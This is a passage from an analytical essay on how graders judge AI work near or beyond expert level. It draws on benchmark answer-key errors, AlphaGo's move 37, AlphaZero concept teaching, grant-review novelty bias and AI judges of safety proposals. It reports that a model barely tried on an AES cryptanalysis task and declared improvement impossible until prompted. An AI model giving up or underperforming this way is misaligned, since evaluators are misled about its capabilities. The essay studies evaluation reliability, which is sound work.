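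The extra term also matters when assessors compare a system with human experts, because experts trained in the same way as the author may be more likely than an AI system to make the author's mistake. As an invented example, suppose 40% of the answer keys are wrong, and experts are right 60% of the time and repeat the author's mistake on 30% of the problems with wrong keys. They score 36% + 12% = 48%. A system that is right 75% of the time and never repeats the mistake scores 45%. An assessor would place the system slightly below expert level when it is well above it. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts and answer keys share mistakes.

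### Physics answers that the experts had got wrong

According to the last column of the earlier table, when a very strong system disagrees with the answer key, the key will often be wrong. This happened in October 2026, when *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists contributed the problems, many of them variations on calculations from their own recent papers. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The agents could search the literature and write programs, and an automatic check compared their final answers with the specialists'.

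At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to fail several problems. When Chandra and colleagues examined these cases with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected them, and every corrected answer matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 scored 27 and 21.

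The strongest agent exposed the errors because a stronger agent's rejected answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose five of the 50 reference answers were wrong (the real number is unknown). An agent that is right 98% of the time would have about six answers rejected, five of them correct. An agent that is right 54% of the time would have about 26 rejected, only about three of them correct. An expert rechecking the second agent's rejections would find the reference answer right about four times in five, and might reasonably stop checking.

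Chandra and colleagues describe this re-examination only for Astra. If they didn't check the other agents' rejected answers as carefully, Astra's lead could be inflated, though probably not by much. If the final key applies to all the agents, a corrected reference answer helps every agent that gave the same answer as Astra. Another agent would lose a deserved point only if its correct answer differed from the final key. Astra agreed with that key on 49 of 50 problems, so Astra and the expert would nearly always have to have made the same mistake. This is possible, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

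Such shared mistakes would raise Astra's own score. Rechecking only the rejected answers removes false rejections but leaves any false acceptances, so the remaining bias can only be upward. The risk would be greater if graders gave points to individual answers on appeal instead of correcting the key, because only the system whose answers they reread would gain.

Epoch AI also applied its January correction unevenly. After fixing the misstated Tier 4 problem, it gave a second attempt only to models that had scored above 10% on the tier. This could have cut a weaker model's score by at most one problem in 48, or about 2 percentage points.

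TheoPhysEval also had questions with more than one defensible answer. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the agents' answers found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept the alternatives the agents had chosen. The one problem Astra never solved is also odd. It asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve, and the expected solution relies on what the paper calls "some play on the terms in the prompt".

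They suspect that other physics benchmarks have similar faults. Pass rates on their problems were higher than on some existing benchmarks, even though they thought their problems looked more advanced. They also cite recent work suggesting that the grading in some of those benchmarks is inaccurate.

### Equivalent answers that a judge misread

A correct reference answer doesn't help if the grader can't tell that a response agrees with it. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so Chandra and colleagues gave every quantity a value and asked for numbers. One question originally asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. They added the particle's mass, its speed and the properties of the material, so that the answer became a number a program could check. This let them avoid using an AI judge, which they regarded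 as an additional source of error.

In the study by Ballon and colleagues, Omni-Judge was wrong in nearly all its sampled disagreements with GPT-5 mini, mostly about whether answers were equivalent. In one case it rejected a fraction because it was simplified differently in the reference answer.

Omni-Judge erred in both directions, sometimes rejecting equivalent answers and sometimes accepting answers that weren't equivalent. It disagreed with GPT-5 mini, the other judge, on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but the overall scores they gave GPT-5 differed by only about 1 point. That implies that GPT-5 mini alone accepted roughly 190 of those answers and Omni-Judge alone accepted roughly 150. Omni-Judge was nearly always the one in error, which suggests that it wrongly accepted almost as many of GPT-5's answers as it wrongly rejected.

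On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 7 points lower than GPT-5 mini did as a judge, and DeepSeek v3.2 about 10 points lower, but it scored GPT-5 about 2 points higher. The difference between the two judges therefore doesn't follow the models' capability in any simple way. It may depend on how each model writes its answers.

A better judge can also follow a wrong reference answer more faithfully. Of the 100 disagreements the mathematicians examined, 14 came from faults in the dataset, including 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, and GPT-5 had given a more general answer that includes it. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction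 to treat the reference answer as correct and rejected GPT-5's answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for the wrong reasons.

Neither judge handled questions without a checkable answer well. Ballon and colleagues found 61 problems in the original benchmark that came from olympiad questions with a picture, and the picture was usually missing. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. Another problem asked for an estimate. GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's own rule, but the judge marked it wrong because it wasn't exact.

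### Tests that demanded one particular solution

In programming, the reference answer is usually a set of tests, and different programs can pass them. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Li used to study AI judges. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

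In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so could reject code that worked. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which a strong model had trouble with. That makes 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. If the faulty tests rejected every correct patch, no model could score above 84%, and the best models were already at about 81%.

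Some models may have passed faulty tests because they had memorized the answers. The benchmark's problems and their original fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks. A model that has memorized the maintainers' fix will choose the function name the tests require, so its m in the extended formula is high. An equally capable model that worked out its own fix would score lower, so faulty tests can change the ranking when some models were trained on more of the answers than others.

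### How these faults differ from an unrecognised idea

The hypothesis is that graders reject superhuman work because they can't see that it is right. None of the errors above happened that way. The physicists accepted Astra's answers after rechecking their own calculations, and the mathematicians could confirm that two expressions were equal. The software tests came closest, because they rejected working solutions that differed from the one the author had in mind, but the difference was often as trivial as a name.

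Grading against an answer key can even help unfamiliar work get credit. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. The model got credit because its answer matched the key, and no one had to judge whether the shortcut was legitimate. A grader who compared the model's reasoning with the author's might have hesitated to give credit.

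The capability gap still matters indirectly, because the people who work out the reference answers will get some wrong on problems at the edge of their ability. More capable systems will then get some of these problems right. An error in a reference answer is usually easy to settle once someone knows where to look, unlike a failure to recognise a new idea, and AI increasingly points people to these errors.

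| Benchmark | Main fault | How people found it | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Errors in problems or their answers | Review of the whole dataset, then human checks | Flagged about a third of the problems |
| TheoPhysEval | Errors in experts' solutions | Experts rechecked problems that GPT-6 Astra seemed to fail | The model being graded exposed the errors |
| Omni-MATH | Misjudged equivalence, some wrong keys | Mathematicians examined disagreements between two judges | A stronger judge exposed the weaker one, and several models helped check hard cases |
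| SWE-bench Verified | Tests too specific or too broad | Engineers reviewed problems that o3 often failed | The model's failures determined which problems they reviewed |

These audits may overstate how much false rejection dominates. The TheoPhysEval check and the SWE-bench audit started from answers that had failed, so they could find correct work marked wrong but not flawed work that had passed. Ballon and colleagues sampled disagreements in both directions and found that the errors on GPT-5's answers were split almost evenly between false rejections and false acceptances. Li had a model recheck selected SWE-bench patches, both passes and failures, and the model disputed more of the passes than of the failures.

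On tests of dangerous capability, developers may have an incentive to leave errors in the answer key uncorrected. When a model fails a mathematics problem, its developer has good reason to check the key, since a correction would raise the score. When a model fails a question about pathogens, a correction would make it look more dangerous and could oblige the developer to add safeguards, so nobody gains commercially from contesting the mark. Assessors could compensate by routinely rechecking rejected answers on these tests, starting with questions where several strong models gave the same one.

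## AlphaGo's move 37 and recognition by results

The rules of a game decide who won, so the result doesn't depend on an answer key that could be wrong. The best-known case of experts doubting a strong idea from an AI system comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's research company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

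### A stone on the fifth line

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever encloses more of the board wins. Enclosing space is easiest near an edge, because the edge already closes off one side. The web page *Move 37* summarises the conventional teaching that the third and fourth lines from the edge are the most efficient for claiming territory, and that a stone on the fifth leaves too much space between it and the edge.

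AlphaGo played Black in game two. Move 37, its 19th stone, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. This is a normal move against a stone on the third line. The opponent pushes along the third line and gets the two lines below it as territory, while the attacker gets a wall facing the centre. But Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so the same exchange would have given him three lines of territory instead of two.

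AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, and according to Google, the program's data showed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some people watching thought the move must be a glitch. Fan Hui, the European champion, was puzzled too, but according to a Wired article reproduced on cur.at, after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board.

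Opinion changed within a day. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), published on the date of the game, praised the "creative shoulder hit" and noted that AlphaGo had even ended up with 10 points of territory there, but Kierulf already knew that AlphaGo had won. Fan Hui recognised the move's merit in ten seconds, which is better evidence that an expert can do so without waiting for the result. However, he had lost all five of his own games against AlphaGo and had since advised its developers, so he had good reason to give a strange move a second look.

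### What the win settled

The win didn't prove that move 37 was good, since AlphaGo could have won in spite of it. The 1-in-10,000 estimate didn't prove it either, because it measures how surprising a move is, not how strong. Lee's move 78 in game four was equally improbable by the same data, and he won that game. Better evidence about move 37 comes from a later program, KataGo, whose analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) recommends one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo is also a grader, but its record of winning games is a reason to trust its judgment.

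The result did settle who had played better overall, which the experts couldn't tell during play. According to the American Go E-Journal, professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midway point. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes something similar in game one. Near the end, the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, called the game "very close," while Hassabis shook his head because he knew AlphaGo was winning. Lee then resigned. As graders, these commentators would have left both games undecided.

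AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, so the capability gap was still small enough for him to win a game. At move 37, graders briefly doubted a system that was only slightly better than they were. We can't tell from this how experts would treat ideas from a system much further ahead.

### Manheim's argument about competition

In Manheim's chess example, once programs have overtaken grandmasters, developers can still rank the programs by having them play each other. He adds that games against grandmasters wouldn't be enough, because someone who loses every game can't tell whether the opponent is a little better or far better.

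The rating formula given earlier shows how quickly results against a grandmaster stop distinguishing between stronger programs. A program rated 800 points above a grandmaster should score about 99% against them, and one rated 1,200 points above about 99.9%. Over 100 games, the grandmaster would expect one point against the weaker program and a tenth of a point against the stronger, a difference too small to tell the programs apart. If the programs play each other, the stronger should score ten points out of eleven.

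In 2017, AlphaGo Master won all its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, and other leading professionals. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat Master 89–11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. Both programs would have had nearly perfect scores against people.

Manheim argues that most fields have nothing like this. In contest mathematics, the best humans and AI systems both now get full marks, so the test can't show how far ahead the AI is. With self-driving cars, we can count accidents, but the cars obey the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds.

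In these examples, a ceiling on the measurement hides how good a system is without marking its work wrong. The hypothesis depends on the stronger claim that graders will reject good work. Manheim supports that claim with an example from medicine, where doctors would refuse a treatment they believed harmful. However, whether patients recover doesn't depend on doctors' opinions, so a trial could vindicate a treatment that no doctor understood. But there may be no one willing to run the trial, since doctors won't give patients something they expect to hurt them, and in such cases the experts' judgement decides which ideas get tested.

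### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Professionals would have gained little from superhuman play if it had stayed incomprehensible. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played KataGo's choice. Comparing players' results wouldn't have shown whether professionals as a group had improved, because every game between two people has one winner and one loser however well they play.

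The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Copying can't fully explain the rise, since the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that points to AI as the cause. Korean army players without access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

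Shin and colleagues also looked at the move in each game that first made the sequence of play historically new. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to about 0.09. Before 2016, professionals were therefore right on average to distrust unfamiliar moves, though rejecting move 37 on sight was a mistake.

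Even in Go, expert opinion sometimes prevails over results. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a reply in one opening that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals stopped playing it. It is unclear whether he was right, and win rates could hardly have settled the question, because a single move usually changes the odds so little. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 10,000 games. Beheim's whole collection has about 118,000 games from four centuries.

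### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess has provided a more direct test of whether experts can come to recognise superhuman ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing itself. They compared the lines of play it preferred with those it had considered and rejected, looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the two, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They then collected positions in which the same pattern lay behind AlphaZero's plan and used them as puzzles.

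Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the analysis | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
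| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since only four grandmasters took part and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The first round may also have taught the grandmasters to look for odd moves. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing the analysis, so the study can't separate that effect from learning the concepts.

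One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had missed. The natural move brings a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from another square, which provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, and then retreats to the natural square. The benefit becomes clear only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster chose the natural move but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the analysis.

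That reaction is closer to what a grader does than the puzzle scores are, because a grader has to recognise a good move, not find it. It suggests that experts can accept an idea that breaks their principles once they see the supporting lines. But the grandmasters knew that the analysis came from a program far stronger than they are, so some of their approval may have been deference. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the study, reports that even after the training, in the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move, the right one, in their notes and then chose something else.

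The way Schut and colleagues chose concepts made success more likely. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, so the grandmasters saw only ideas already known to be teachable to a machine. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a test for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so these percentages don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

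### The attack on HAWK

Codebreaking is an example outside games of work that people can judge by its result. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which a sender signs a message with a secret key and anyone can use the matching public key to check who sent it. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, then found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

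Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, before making it public. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post written the day after publication, a cryptography researcher judged that HAWK would now very likely not become a standard. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys could offset the attack, but would remove much of the efficiency that was its main attraction.

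Checking the attack is far easier than finding it, which meant searching through many mathematical ideas, most of which lead nowhere. A sceptic can create a new pair of keys, keep the secret one, give the attack program only what a real attacker would have, and see whether it recovers the secret key. Guessing the key by luck is practically impossible, so success is convincing even to someone who doesn't understand the method. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

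That test covers only a small version of HAWK. Its designers expected that breaking this version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack needs about 2³⁸, which is about 67 million times fewer. The larger keys proposed for real use are still too strong to break in practice, so the support for the claim that they are weaker than advertised is a mathematical argument, along with the attack's success on the small version.

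The same model also sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody can run even the improved attack, which would take about 2⁸⁹ operations. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. The cryptography researcher draws the same contrast between the two results in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* and warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

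This comparison limits the predicted rise in false rejections to work that someone has to judge by reading it. When success is visible without expert judgement, as with a won game or a working attack, a wider capability gap gives graders no new reason to reject good work. The same is true of machine-checked proofs, except that someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Among dangerous capabilities, tests of hacking can often check whether an attack works, but graders have to judge a weapon design by reading it because the test can't involve building the weapon.

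A working attack proves that the model can do something, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. In the first AES runs, Claude declared that improving on the known attacks was impossible and barely tried. It succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. Assessors who had stopped after those first runs would have wrongly concluded from a correctly recorded failure that the model lacked the ability.

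A model can also reject a good idea when there is no capability gap. Two copies of the model worked on the central idea behind the HAWK attack, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other found a way to use it.

### Rejected ideas that nobody hears about

Move 37 and AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre are known examples because something eventually showed that they were good. If experts reject a good idea and nobody tests it, it doesn't become a known example. A collection of famous cases will therefore always suggest that experts eventually recognise good ideas.

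The same selection makes experts look too dismissive, because people forget the bad ideas they rightly turned down. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 unfamiliar ideas, 100 of them good. Experts reject 60 of the good ideas and 855 of the 900 bad ones. Later events happen to test a tenth of the rejected good ideas.

| Rejected ideas | Number | What people later remember |
|---|---|---|
| Good, later vindicated | 6 | Experts were wrong, then changed their minds |
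| Good, never tested | 54 | Nothing |
| Bad | 855 | Little or nothing |

In all six remembered cases, the experts were wrong at first and later corrected themselves. But 93% of all their rejections were right, and 90% of their wrong rejections were never corrected. Their false rejection rate is 60%, which can't be estimated from those six cases. Estimating it would require testing a random sample of the rejected ideas, which is possible for moves in a game but often impossible for treatments or weapon designs.

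A better grader can sometimes find lost ideas in old records. When Shin and colleagues used KataGo to grade seven decades of Go, they noticed that the first ten moves of professional games seemed to get slightly better in the 1980s and then worse again. They suggest that players may have discovered stronger openings and, without fully appreciating them, gone back to weaker ones. That explanation is a guess, but nobody could have looked for the change until a superhuman program could grade the old games.

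## Expert reviewers and unusually novel research proposals

Grant reviewing is a natural place to check whether experts turn down good ideas because the ideas are unfamiliar. Doubts about AlphaGo's move 37 didn't last, because AlphaGo won the game within hours. Reviewers of research proposals have to decide before there is any result, and their decision often determines whether there will ever be one. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

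### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues modified a real grant competition at a US medical school, which drew 150 proposals of about six pages each for research on diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 reviews, or about 14 per proposal. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. They rated each proposal from 1 to 10 for its impact on disease care, patients or research, and the 12 proposals with the highest averages won $2,500 each.

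To measure novelty without asking for anyone's opinion, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with the standard keywords that libraries use to index medical papers. They paired each of a proposal's keywords with every other and calculated the share of pairs that no earlier paper in PubMed, a database of medical research, had combined. A typical proposal had 12 keywords and therefore 66 pairs. They ranked the proposals by this share. They also measured how close each reviewer's work was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers.

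A straight-line fit predicts that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one if the two were otherwise alike (standard error 0.64). But among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty actually raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal also scored it about 0.9 points lower than those whose work was furthest from it (standard error 0.33). Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Ranking the proposals by the closest specialists' scores, instead of by the average of all reviewers' scores, would have moved a typical proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

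Reviewers who knew less about a subject were more generous, which counts against the hypothesis if distance from the subject is a rough stand-in for a capability gap. Distance also made no detectable difference to the novelty penalty. If reviewers had marked novel proposals down because they couldn't follow them, we would expect specialists to penalize novelty less than outsiders. But all the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers at one institution, so even the least informed knew a great deal.

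The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, but novelty can't be. Boudreau and colleagues therefore adjusted for each proposal's topic, length, references and figures, and for its author's publication record. They had that information for only 689 of the reviews, which is about 49 proposals at 14 reviews each. Novelty varies only between proposals, so the estimate depends on far fewer independent cases than there are reviews.

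The reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others. More reviews would average out the quirks of individual reviewers, but they wouldn't remove a penalty that most reviewers apply.

### When a low score is the right one

Boudreau and colleagues never learned how good the proposals were, so nobody can calculate a false rejection rate from their data. They say they can't rule out that highly novel research has worse results on average, in which case a lower score would be correct.

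Later citations provide some evidence about how novel work turns out. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. They found that novel papers tended to be recognized late. In the first years after publication these papers were less likely to be among the most cited, and they typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) than expected.

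This is fairly good evidence of false rejection, because work that other scientists later came to value scored low on early citation counts. But the data cover only published papers, so they leave out work that no funder or journal accepted and novel projects that failed. Wang and colleagues describe novel research as "high risk/high gain", and a reviewer who sees the risk is not making a mistake.

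Reviewers can have a high false rejection rate even when they judge the odds perfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of conventional projects succeed and 20% of highly novel ones do. The reviewers know these rates but can't tell which projects will succeed, and they accept a project only if it is more likely than not to work. They therefore reject every highly novel project, including the 20% that would have succeeded.

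| | 100 conventional projects | 100 highly novel projects |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 60 | 20 |
| Accepted | 100 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 60 | 80 |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 100% |
| Net bias | +40 points | −20 points |

The reviewers reject every novel project that would have worked, yet they are right more often about novel projects than about conventional ones. Their bias comes from turning a probability into a yes or a no, not from undervaluing novelty.

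Favoring conventional projects because they succeed more often can still be a poor policy. If 20 of 100 novel projects succeed and 60 of 100 conventional ones do, but each novel success is worth ten times as much, the novel projects are worth 200 units in total and the conventional ones 60. The same problem arises in assessing dangerous capabilities, because one workable weapon plan matters more than any number of useless ones. An average feasibility score, or a judgment that each plan will probably fail, can be accurate and still not show whether any of the plans would work.

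### AI ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Experts can also give novelty too much credit. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas and slightly less feasible. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the study is now more useful as a test of the reviewers than as a guide to what AI can do.

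The same researchers then checked what the ratings were worth. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 experts carry out ideas from both sources, which they handed out at random. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether a person or an AI system had supplied the idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, gives the changes in average score between the idea and the finished project:

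| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 | −1.04 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 | −1.84 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 | −1.83 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 | −1.35 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, giving them an average of 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The human ideas also scored somewhat lower overall, so reviewers may have been stricter with finished papers, but that can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much more. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the study also ruled out the experts' changes to the ideas during execution as an explanation.

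Part of the fall probably comes from how the AI system picked its ideas. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Ideas that win a tournament like this tend to look better than they are, as the AI judge's favourite of 16 programs did in Zhou's experiment. A human researcher chooses among far fewer candidates.

The reviewers thus overrated the AI ideas, which is the opposite of what the second half of the hypothesis predicts but agrees with the first half. A 2024 language model was hardly beyond the understanding of experts in its own field, and its ideas were good enough that their weaknesses didn't show until someone ran the experiments. The study therefore provides little evidence about ideas that reviewers can't follow.

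### AI judges and the preferences of safety researchers

Spending 100 hours on every idea is too slow for routine assessment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether AI judges can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

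Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% for revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from such judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer in these pairs 77% of the time.

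The low initial figure is a reason for caution about expert panels in general, including those that rate a model's help with weapons. Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements and attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing of relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. For example, one researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while a colleague disliked it because it wasn't new.

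The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other 18 models did no better than chance.

The comparison between the models and the researchers is not quite even. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements with each other and the models hadn't. The reply conceded that "models perform worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" might be a fairer conclusion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

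Poor taste doesn't explain all of Fable 5's errors. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and graders were instructed not to dwell on how well it did so. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

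Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 did better when it reasoned longer, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at the highest effort setting. In their LessWrong post on *TASTE*, they suggest that future models could match the researchers.

### Why agreement can't show who is right

A low score on this benchmark could mean that a model judges proposals badly, or that it judges them well and the researchers don't. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability q and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

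q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this equal to the estimated 77% gives q = 87%. A judge with perfect taste would then score 87% on the benchmark, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

But the equation has a second solution, q = 13%. Researchers who were nearly always misled by the same feature of the proposals would agree with each other just as often. In that case Fable 5 would be right only 36% of the time, and a model that scored below chance would have the best judgement. Nobody believes that safety researchers are wrong this often, but the agreement rate can't rule it out. Only results could rule out this or the milder possibility that researchers share a mistaken preference on some kinds of proposal.

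*TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that does use results, though it tests a different part of research. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the score did not depend on anyone finding the experiments convincing. This is encouraging about the models' research judgement, but a model may be good at choosing experiments with a measurable goal and still be poor at choosing which safety problem deserves four months of work.

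### Which kind of novelty reviewers reward

The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study seem to have preferred novel proposals. Five AI models compared the proposals in each pair for novelty, and their ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. The models' own preferences were almost unrelated to their novelty ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI reviewers of papers concentrated on technical validity and gave novelty less weight than experts did. Replacing human reviewers with AI judges could therefore remove a reward for novelty rather than a penalty.

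This still conflicts with the medical school result, where the most novel proposals did worst. One likely reason is that the proposals differed in how novel they were. The medical reviewers also rewarded novelty up to a point, and penalised only the proposals that combined topics in the most unusual ways. A language model that writes ideas after reading summaries of recent papers will usually stay within the field's vocabulary, so its ideas may be new enough to interest reviewers but not strange enough to worry them. This explanation is a guess, because no study has compared the two groups of proposals on one scale.

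The way researchers measure novelty also matters. Keywords can show that a combination has no precedent whether or not a reviewer notices. A reviewer's rating shows only that the idea seems new to that reviewer, and an old idea can seem new to someone who hasn't read the paper it came from. Reviewers can overrate AI ideas for this reason, and may correct the mistake when a finished paper describes the earlier work. Such corrections might account for some of the one-point fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores.

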